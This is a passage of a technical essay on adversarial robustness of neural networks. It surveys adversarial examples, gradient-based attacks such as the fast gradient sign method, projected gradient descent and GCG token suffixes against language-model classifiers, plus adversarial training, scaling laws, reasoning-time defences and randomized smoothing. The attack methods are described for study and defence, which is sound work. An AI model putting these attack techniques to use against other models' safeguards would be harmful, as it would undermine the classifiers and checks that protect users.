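*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the robustness of neural networks, gives two reasons to care about adversarial examples, even though nobody tampered with the pictures in Baltimore County or Oviedo. Many classifiers receive inputs from people who may want to fool them, and searching for errors shows how far a network's use of a label differs from a person's. If a change that nobody can see makes a network stop labelling a picture "bird", the network has not learned to recognise birds in the way its developers assumed, however well it does on ordinary photographs.

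A classifier that resists small adversarial changes may still fail when objects appear in unusual surroundings. The standard test for small images lets an attacker change each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 3 per cent of its range. Replacing a pasture with a beach changes thousands of pixel values by much more than that, so a network could pass the test and still rely on grass to recognise cows. Conversely, a network trained on varied photographs could learn to recognise cows on beaches but still fail when an attacker searches for a small change that fools it. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on natural variation, as it did on neighbouring video frames in Taori and colleagues' comparison.

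### How the search works

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the network output $l$, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. An exact answer is too hard to compute, so they minimised

$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\ l)$$

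The first term is small when the image has hardly changed, and the second is small when the network is confident in the wrong label. The researchers adjusted the constant $c$ until they found a small change that produced the label they wanted, and this worked for every image they tried, on every network. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled altered photographs of different subjects "ostrich". The average change was 0.65 per cent of the pixel range.

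Random noise is far less harmful than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. With random noise of size 1, which makes the digits hard for a person to read, accuracy was still 51 per cent.

The changes also fool networks other than the one the attacker used to find them. Images made to fool a network with two layers of 200 units also fooled a separately trained network with two layers of 100 units in 20 per cent of cases. Random noise 50 per cent stronger never fooled it. Szegedy and colleagues found similar transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Adversarial examples therefore can't be only accidents of one training run, unlike the disagreements between random seeds described earlier.

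Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that the cause is the adding up of many tiny effects described earlier. For a weighted sum of $n$ numbers with weights of average size $m$, a harmful shift of $\varepsilon$ in each number moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the size of the image. This led them to the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one calculation:

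$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ with label $y$. For each pixel, the gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction that increases the loss, and the method moves the pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

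The method works, but the explanation is incomplete. If it were fully correct, the network would behave as one linear function between the original image and the altered one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the two images usually lie in different linear regions, and that the network is less linear in the attack direction than in a random one. Perhaps enough of the small effects still add up for the method to work.

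### Training against the search

Goodfellow and colleagues also used their method for adversarial training. The loss weighted original and attacked digits equally, and the researchers generated new attacks as the network changed. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary digits also improved slightly, though the best result required enlarging the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. When the network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4 per cent.

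They also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size, and these networks still misclassified 86.2 and 90.4 per cent of attacked digits. The effects of random changes on a score mostly cancel, so random noise rarely produces a hard case to train on. Adversarial training searches for hard cases, which is why it takes so much compute.

Later work mostly uses a more general objective, which Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, credit to Madry and colleagues:

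$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\right)\right]$$

The inner part finds the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most without changing any pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer part chooses the weights that minimize the average of these worst losses. Developers approximate the inner part with projected gradient descent. They move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, move any that have passed the limit back to it, and repeat. With a limit of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, four steps in one direction reach the limit, so a ten-step search can use the other six to refine $\delta$.

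Adversarial training still gives rare settings little weight. The maximum in its formula covers only tiny changes to one picture, and the average counts every picture equally, as in ordinary training, so the few pictures from rare settings have little effect. Sagawa and colleagues' work on Waterbirds changes that weighting by concentrating training on the group of pictures the classifier handles worst.

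*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a training step with a ten-step search takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. This is a little less than the earlier rough figure of eleven, probably because a search step doesn't involve calculating how to adjust the weights.

### Predictive patterns that people don't notice

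Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] > 0$$

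and robustly useful if this stays true when an attacker changes each image in the most harmful permitted way:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\ y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

Suppose a faint texture matches the label in 95 of 100 pictures and the object's shape matches it in 85. If both features take only the values +1 and −1, their usefulness is 0.90 and 0.70. If the attacker can reverse the texture in any picture, but the shape in only five of the pictures where it was right, the texture's usefulness falls to −1 and the shape's to 0.60. Ordinary training favours the texture because it is more useful before the attack. A network that ignored the texture would resist the attack but would be right in only 85 per cent of ordinary pictures.

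To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues built two altered versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For the first, they used an adversarially trained network. For each original picture, they took an unrelated one and changed it until the network's last internal layer responded to both in the same way. The changed picture then contained mainly the features that this network used. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was fairly resistant to attack. They made the second version in the same way but used an ordinary network, and a new network trained on those pictures had almost no resistance.

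To build the second dataset, the researchers gave each picture a random target label, altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary network output that label, and recorded the target as correct. Nearly all the pictures look mislabelled to a person, yet a new network trained only on them was accurate on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The labels were unrelated to the visible objects, so the faint changes must have carried information that also holds in normal pictures. This also explains transfer, since two networks with similar training data are likely to learn the same faint patterns.

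The experiments don't show that every adversarial example arises this way. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite examples by Nakkiran that don't use such features, and interference between features in superposition may be another cause. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of the faint patterns are tied to visible ones and are easier to interpret than they look. But the account does explain why making a classifier more robust can lower its accuracy on natural images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that this accuracy also fell when Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features.

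By this definition, the grass behind a cow is a robust feature, because an attacker who can change each pixel by only 3 per cent can't remove it. Adversarial training therefore doesn't train a network to stop using grass, and might make it rely on grass more, since it can no longer use the faint patterns. The same applies to a rifle detector that relies on camouflage clothing.

### What robustness costs in data and parameters

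Another account concerns how much information a classifier needs. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a simple artificial problem with two labels, where each input consists of $d$ numbers. Each number averages +1 under one label and −1 under the other, and the learner doesn't know which label goes with which sign. Random noise hides most of this difference.

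Suppose each input has 10,000 numbers, each with a signal of size 1 and noise of size 4. A learner with one labelled example can use its numbers directly as weights. For a new input with the same label, the weighted sum averages 10,000 and varies by only about 1,700, so the classifier is almost never wrong. But most of each weight is noise. The sizes of the weights add up to about 33,000, so an attacker who shifts each number by 0.3 can lower the sum by 10,000, which brings its average to zero. If the learner averages 100 examples first, much of the noise cancels and the sizes of the weights add up to only about 10,000. The attacker then needs a shift of 1.0 to have the same effect. Ordinary accuracy is close to perfect in both cases, so measuring it would not reveal the difference in robustness.

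Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for an attack of fixed size, robust classification in this problem needs roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples as ordinary classification. With far fewer examples, any learning method will do little better than guessing against the attacker, however much computation it uses.

The number of extra training examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data, as the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also concludes. If each input number can only be +1 or −1, a classifier can round away small changes, and the need for extra examples largely disappears. This may be why MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, is an easy case. Adversarial training gave about 90 per cent accuracy on attacked MNIST digits but only 47 per cent on attacked CIFAR-10 test images, although the CIFAR-10 network fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly.

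*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a related experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, in which a network had to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million new ones. Its boundary was still wrong in most directions, so each sphere had points it would misclassify, which a search would find even though the random test had missed them.

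Robustness may need more parameters as well. A network that resists small changes must not let its output change steeply when the input changes slightly. The steepest rate of change is called the Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes $d$ times as many parameters as merely fitting it. Leaving out the factor for label noise and logarithmic terms, *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) writes the law as

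$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $p$ the number of parameters. With 60,000 MNIST digits of 784 pixels each, a network with one parameter per example has a minimum steepness on the order of $\sqrt{784}$, or 28. To bring that down to about 1, it needs some 47 million parameters. For ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures at 224 by 224 pixels in colour, the same product is about 190 billion.

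These figures only show how the requirement grows. The law leaves out constants, and photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so the real requirement may be much lower. The law also applies only to networks that fit noisy labels with training error below the noise level. Finally, size is necessary but not sufficient, so training can still produce a steep function in a large enough network.

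Later work has relaxed the law's assumptions. The original proof requires the inputs to be spread out regularly, as in a bell curve. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any distribution within a bounded space and obtains a weaker limit of $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $d$. It also shows that if the number of noisy examples grows fast enough with $d$, no smooth function of any size can fit them all. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists extensions of the law to the loss functions that classifiers commonly use.

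In 2018 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk, disagreed about what this means in practice. Yudkowsky argued that no realistic amount of computing power would be enough on its own to remove such errors. Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. The theory fits Christiano's first point, but only experiments can show how large a network and how much data are enough.

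### Image classifiers

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, using more than ten thousand hours of processor time. They varied the size of the network, the number of attack steps, the length of training and other choices, and trained some networks with an extra million synthetic images. They then measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with the usual limit of 8/255. For the best network at each level of compute, they fitted

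$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{0.01}$$

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60 per cent to 61.4. Their best network reached 60.14 per cent.

This rate is discouraging, but it describes only one way of using compute. Networks trained with synthetic images improved considerably faster with compute than those trained without them. When Debenedetti and colleagues followed a published recipe with a reported accuracy of 63.58 per cent, they got 59.92 per cent, so small details of training seem to matter more than a tenfold increase in compute.

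Bartoldson and colleagues put much more of their compute into data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the results with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which combines performance on ordinary and attacked images. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows, but $E'$ remains no matter how large both become. $B'$ and $E'$ depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

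According to the fit, developers should enlarge the network and the dataset at nearly the same rate. Ten times the compute calls for about three times as many parameters and slightly more than three times as many images. The previous record-holding network was too large for its data. With the same training compute, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, against 70.69 for the larger one. With more compute, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71 per cent, the record as of 2024. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks later results. Their record-setting network was 93.68 per cent accurate on unaltered images, while the best ordinary networks were close to 100.

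The law predicts that further scaling will bring slow gains and then a plateau near 90 per cent, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Human performance is also about 90 per cent, and reaching it would take roughly $10^{30}$ FLOPs. The researchers equate this to running 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time for about 3,000 years. It is several hundred million times the compute used for their record network, which was a little over $10^{21}$ FLOPs.

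The plateau depends partly on which formula is fitted. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler curve without a floor. For one set of synthetic images, the simpler curve predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ FLOPs, while the formula above predicts 0.61 and has a floor of 0.56. As with the two curves for Zimmerli and colleagues' models, both fit the networks that the researchers trained, and telling them apart would require far larger experiments.

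To test whether the predicted plateau in accuracy is real, the researchers examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified these attacked images. Assuming the three people would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46 per cent, close to the plateau. The three people did considerably better on the unaltered versions of the same images, so the attack had made the images harder for people too.

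The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted what a person could see. In some, the object had become unrecognisable. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, the object appeared to be something else, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes similar results by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that attacks on robust networks changed what people saw in larger photographs, while random changes of the same size had no effect.

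A classifier that always named what was visible would therefore score at most about 93 per cent on this test, apart from lucky guesses, which supports a limit below 100 per cent. But the invalid images don't explain the network's other mistakes. Removing those images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49 per cent and the estimate for people to 96.46 per cent, but the gap is about 17 points either way.

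The human study is small, and no attacker searched for images that would fool the participants, so 90.46 per cent is a high estimate of human robustness. The scaling results also cover only one dataset of tiny images and one family of networks. They do show that closing the gap with the methods of 2024 would have taken an extremely large amount of extra compute.

### Text classifiers

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured the compute used by both attackers and defenders of language models. They turned Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text at every size, into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters for tasks such as detecting spam emails. They also used a newer family, Qwen2.5. Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of a text and repeatedly swaps them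 for others that make the classifier more likely to err. Unlike a change to pixels, the added text is visible, but it means nothing to a reader.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

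Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 new examples and trained the model on a mixture of 1,000 attacked and ordinary examples. Five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90 to below 20 per cent on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent. Larger models needed fewer rounds than small ones to reach the same robustness, but each round took more compute, so they used more in total.

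Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the published data to calculate how much more. Canale registered the method of analysis before looking at the outcomes, which prevents a researcher from choosing whichever method gives the most striking result. The analysis covers eight Pythia sizes up to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs each. It counts all the compute spent on adversarial training, including the search, until GCG succeeds against a spam classifier at most 10 per cent of the time. For a model with $N$ parameters, the fitted cost is

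$$\text{defence compute} \propto N^{0.60}$$

with a 95 per cent interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger needs about four times as much defence compute ($10^{0.60} = 4.0$), or between 2.6 and 6 times as much at the ends of the interval. Its original training costs ten times as much, because every Pythia model processed the same amount of text. Defence therefore becomes relatively cheaper, falling from about 0.3 per cent of the original training compute at the smallest size to 0.03 per cent at the largest.

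On three other tasks the exponents were between 0.35 and 0.49, although one of these estimates was too uncertain to support a conclusion. All of these results call for caution because they come from a single author's reanalysis of another team's data on small open models, with the attack strength fixed at 128 rounds. The training recipe also changed with model size. The smallest model had 60 rounds of adversarial training against attacks that slowly grew stronger, while the largest had only five. Canale notes that this probably inflated the compute figures for small models and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models did share a recipe, but the interval for their exponent of 0.25 runs from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle the question.

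### Cheaper defence, persistent attackers

Howe and colleagues nevertheless found that attackers had the advantage at every model size studied. They measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2 per cent of the time as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. When the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could maintain that success rate by less than doubling its own, so attacks succeeded more often if both doubled.

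This is compatible with Canale's result, because one compares budgets for the same model and the other compares models of different sizes. The following example, in arbitrary units of compute, uses Canale's exponent and assumes that an attack with a fixed number of rounds takes ten times as much compute on a model ten times larger, since each round runs the model.

| | Small model | Model ten times larger |
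|---|---|---|
| Original training | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Defence | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Defence as a share of original training | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Attack on one text | 10 | 100 |

Suppose that on either model, doubling the defender's compute forces the attacker to use 1.4 times as much to keep the same success rate. The defender then uses another 1,000 units and the attacker another 4 on the small model, compared with another 4,000 and 40 on the larger one. On both models, the attacker gains if both sides increase their compute by the same proportion. But the larger model is harder to attack, because an attack takes 2.5 per cent as much compute as the defence, compared with 1 per cent on the small model. If this trend continued to much larger models, an attack would eventually take more compute than the defence. Howe and colleagues suggest the same possibility, but Canale's figures come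 from their data and so don't independently support it.

The total compute each side needs also depends on how the classifier is used. The developer does adversarial training once, while the attacker needs compute for every text. But a spammer may need only one message to get through, and may be able to prepare it on a small model and hope that it also fools the large one, as Szegedy and colleagues' altered digits sometimes did.

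A defender also has to choose the right attack to train against. Training against GCG helped models of all sizes resist BEAST, a weaker attack that adds text one token at a time. Training against random tokens helped much less. In Canale's analysis, no model trained that way met the 10 per cent target against GCG, at any size or level of compute.

Howe and colleagues also put the added text in positions that training had not covered. When it appeared 90 per cent of the way through the message instead of at the end, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted it. Larger size helped with a small departure from the training attacks but not with a large one, even though the method of attack was the same. Showing a classifier a clarinet instead of a rifle is a different kind of change,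 and a vendor would have to test for it separately.

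## Testing whether more computation per decision helps

People who can't retrain a classifier can use more computation on each input. A vision-language model can reason for longer before it answers, which may correct an error in its initial reading of the picture. Any classifier can also process several versions of an input and take a vote, which corrects mistakes that vary from one run to the next. Certified prediction takes this vote over thousands of noisy copies, enough to guarantee with high confidence that no sufficiently small change to the picture would alter the answer.

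### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose that a vision-language model answers the same question about a picture several times, with some randomness in each answer, and the majority decides. If the answers are independent, the majority is right this often:

| | One answer | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture the model usually gets right | 70% | 78% | 92% | 98% |
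| Picture the model usually gets wrong | 40% | 35% | 25% | 15% |

Voting strengthens whichever answer is more frequent, so it makes the result worse for a picture that the model usually gets wrong. Statisticians express the limit by splitting the average squared error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average output and the correct one, and variance measures how widely single outputs scatter around that average. If a system averages $E$ independent outputs, then

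$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{E}$$

If the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.08, the error is 0.12 for one output, 0.06 for the average of four and 0.045 for the average of 16. Averaging more outputs cannot bring the error below 0.04.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) checked this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell as the formula predicts and the bias stayed the same.

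An ordinary image classifier gives the same output every time it processes the same picture, so a tester has to vary the picture or the network. Two of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50s gave different labels for half of the ObjectNet pictures, so a vote among separately trained networks could correct some of those errors, but not errors from a shortcut that all the networks share, such as the surgical ink. Averaging over slightly shifted or noisy copies of one picture doesn't remove an error caused by the background, because every copy shows the same background. A tight crop can remove a misleading background, but the gain then comes from better evidence, not from averaging.

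### Reasoning time against attackers

The best evidence that longer reasoning helps comes from attacks on text. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models from OpenAI, reasoned, without adversarially training them for these tasks. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker filled with examples that all gave the answer 42. Longer passages fooled the models more often, but for any given passage length, the attack's success rate tended to zero as reasoning increased.

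Reasoning helped less when the rules were ambiguous, because attackers could find requests that did not clearly break them. In a test with 40 human attackers, a successful attack took 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in smaller open models. But when attackers had access to the intermediate reasoning steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

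Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images. Its accuracy generally rose with more reasoning on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that were hard for earlier classifiers, and on Attack-Bard, 200 photographs with adversarial changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value, designed to fool other models. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that the attacks on Attack-Bard succeeded 46 per cent of the time at the start and still succeeded 39 per cent of the time at the highest level of reasoning.

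McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble what the model saw in training. They call this explanation the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). A model has to recognise those parts before it can reason or follow instructions about them. Adversarial training makes attacked pictures more familiar, so it should make later reasoning more useful.

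One example shows how reasoning can depend on recognition. LLaVA-v1.5, a vision-language model not trained adversarially, described an attacked picture of an American coot, a dark water bird, as an abstract representation of a person swimming. The researchers gave only this description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose "seashore" with both a small and a large reasoning budget. Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5, a version adversarially trained in two stages, described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude chose "redshank" with the small budget and the correct label, "American coot", with the large one.

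To test the hypothesis more broadly, the researchers had five models classify the Attack-Bard pictures and their unaltered originals, either directly or after describing the picture in up to 500 tokens. FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 is an intermediate case because only its image-processing part had some adversarial training. The LLaVA models chose among 30 labels and the two larger models among 1,000, so accuracies can be compared only within each group.

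| Model | Originals: direct | Originals: reasoned | Attacked: direct | Attacked: reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

On attacked pictures, only the two models with adversarial training made gains that were statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. This is weaker support than it sounds, because LLaVA-v1.5 gained 6.5 points and FARE 9.5, a difference of six pictures out of 200 that chance could easily produce. The results for the two large models are stronger evidence, since each gained about 5 points less on attacked pictures than on the originals. They also show that a large model without adversarial training can remain very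 easy to fool.

Training made more difference than reasoning. Without reasoning, Delta2 was 24 points more accurate than LLaVA-v1.5 on attacked pictures. But on the original pictures, LLaVA-v1.5 was 9.5 points more accurate when both models used reasoning. A buyer who worries about unusual settings and not about attackers might therefore lose accuracy by choosing Delta2, the robust model.

A stronger attack gave clearer differences. The researchers used the model's own gradients to search for image changes that would make it give a wrong colour, shape or texture, such as calling a football a cube. They added a sentence with the correct answer to the prompt ("A round soccer ball sits in the grass") and told the model to trust the text over the picture. The extra computation came from repeating that sentence five times. With changes of up to 64/255, the average number of search steps needed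 rose from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA-v1.5, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2. With a limit of 16/255, FARE also seemed to benefit, going from 18.8 to 27.2 steps. This supports the idea that a robust model follows instructions better under attack. But a gun detector has no sentence with the correct answer to repeat, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well extra computation would help one.

The researchers also tested InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Thousands of tokens of reasoning helped it little until they adversarially trained its image-processing part. For a picture of a weevil, the adversarially trained version's reasoning included 28 mentions of the insect's snout, and its classification was correct. The original version's reasoning mentioned the snout four times and concluded that it was absent, which led to a wrong answer.

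More robust models didn't always benefit more from reasoning. When McDonald and colleagues trained InternVL against smaller changes, it resisted the attacks better before reasoning but gained less from reasoning. They suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible gain. The hypothesis is best read as a claim that reasoning needs some initial robustness to help, not that more robustness always makes reasoning more valuable.

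### Reasoning about unexpected objects

An image of someone in camouflage holding a clarinet is unaltered and consists of familiar parts, so reasoning should help here if familiar parts are enough. Li and colleagues tested this on ORIC, the benchmark of unexpected objects described earlier. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and also after further training on 600 similar questions, in which the model had to reason before answering.

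| Qwen3-VL-8B | F1 score | Present objects found | Absent objects rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 79.55 | 74.6% | 84.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 78.46 | 74.7% | 82.3% |
| Further training, with reasoning | 82.79 | 75.9% | 89.8% |

With reasoning, the model scored about one point lower, a difference that may well be chance on 2,000 questions. It found nearly the same number of unexpected objects but reported more objects that weren't there. Perhaps reasoning about a scene leads the model to expect the things that usually belong in it. If so, more reasoning could strengthen the expectation that causes the mistake.

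Further training raised the score, mainly by reducing false reports, but the model still missed about one in four of the objects present. Li and colleagues don't report the trained model's score without reasoning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of the reasoning.

Differences in task and model may explain why this result looks inconsistent with the gains of about 10 points on unaltered pictures in McDonald and colleagues' study. Choosing among 30 labels for the main subject of a photograph can require comparing details, such as the shape of a beak, and describing those details may help. The questions in ORIC are often about whether a small object is present at all, and a network that has not detected the object has no details to describe. A newer model may also already make better use of the image without being told to reason.

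### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues, in the study that also tested averaging, asked whether the errors of reasoning models come mainly from bias or from variance. They sampled at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. For each set of questions, they calculated error-incoherence:

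$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

An incoherence of 0 means that the model repeats the same mistakes, and an incoherence of 1 means that all its error comes from inconsistency. Incoherence doesn't measure how large the error is. A model with a squared bias of 0.15 and a variance of 0.05 has an error of 0.20 and an incoherence of 0.25. A model with a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08 has half the error, 0.10, but an incoherence of 0.8.

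Errors were more incoherent on questions that led to longer reasoning, but those questions were also harder, which could explain the pattern. To control for difficulty, the researchers split repeated answers to the same question at the median length. The longer answers were considerably more incoherent but about equally accurate.

When Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy on the science questions improved, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A larger budget may give a model room to check its work, whereas a model that reasons for unusually long on its own may be stuck. Zaremba and colleagues likewise found that, at all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 per cent of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. Unusually long reasoning is therefore grounds for distrusting an answer, even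 if longer reasoning helps on average.

It is uncertain how far this applies to image classification, because the study didn't include any. The same calculation works for pictures, since a multiple-choice question is formally a classification task. An ordinary image network always gives the same output for the same picture, so it has no variance in this sense, and all its error counts as bias. Vision-language models can vary between runs, but Li and colleagues found ORIC questions that the best models got wrong in all four wordings, which suggests that at least some errors about unexpected objects are consistent. To learn how many, a tester could sample 30 answers to each ORIC question and calculate the bias and variance.

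### Certified prediction

An attacker who knows that a system takes a vote can search for a change that shifts the majority. Randomized smoothing puts a limit on what such a search can achieve. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to every pixel value, classify many such copies and return the most frequent label. If the network gives that label to a noisy copy with a probability of at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, the majority label can't change as long as the attacker's change is smaller than

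$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For a probability of 0.9 it gives 1.28, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius $R$ is 0.64. Each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in these values. A change of size 1.0 could move one value from 0 to 1, or 1,000 values by about 0.03 each.

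The proof considers the network that would be easiest to fool among all those with the same probability $p$. Its boundary between labels is flat and lies at right angles to the attacker's change $\delta$. Adding the change then lowers the label's probability from $p$ to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half until the size of the change, $\|\delta\|$, reaches $R$. Any other network with the same $p$ is at least as hard to fool, so the guarantee holds for any network design.

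Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a safe lower limit from a sample. Even if all $n$ copies get the same label, the true probability might be slightly below 1. With a failure probability of $\alpha$, the lower limit in this best case is $\alpha^{1/n}$. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, that gives these maximum radii:

| Noisy copies | Lower limit for $p$ | Largest certifiable radius |
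|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.2 |

Going from 100,000 copies to a million takes ten times the computation and extends the radius by only 14 per cent. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies, so a million would have taken about 18 minutes. More noise also extends the radius, but it makes the object harder to recognise. With $\sigma = 0.5$, their network was 57 per cent accurate on ImageNet, compared with about 76 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. It was both correct and certified to a radius of 1.0 on 37 per cent of the pictures.

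A system that skips the certificate can use fewer copies. With 100 copies and $\sigma = 0.25$, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the system gave no answer for 12 per cent of the pictures because the vote was too close. At that speed, processing the estimated 820 million frames a day from Baltimore County's cameras would take about 1,400 processors running around the clock. Newer hardware is faster, but the computation still grows in proportion to the number of copies.

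The guarantee doesn't cover changes to an object's surroundings. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If a new background changes half of them by 0.2 each, the change has a size of about 55, nearly 30 times the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote alone can't support a larger guarantee, because for any change beyond $R$, some network with the same probabilities would give a different answer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how other kinds of noise can protect regions of other shapes, but these are still regions around the pixel values of one picture. A certificate also doesn't show that the label is correct, since the method will certify "rifle" for a picture of a clarinet if the network gives nearly every noisy copy that label.

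### Choosing a method

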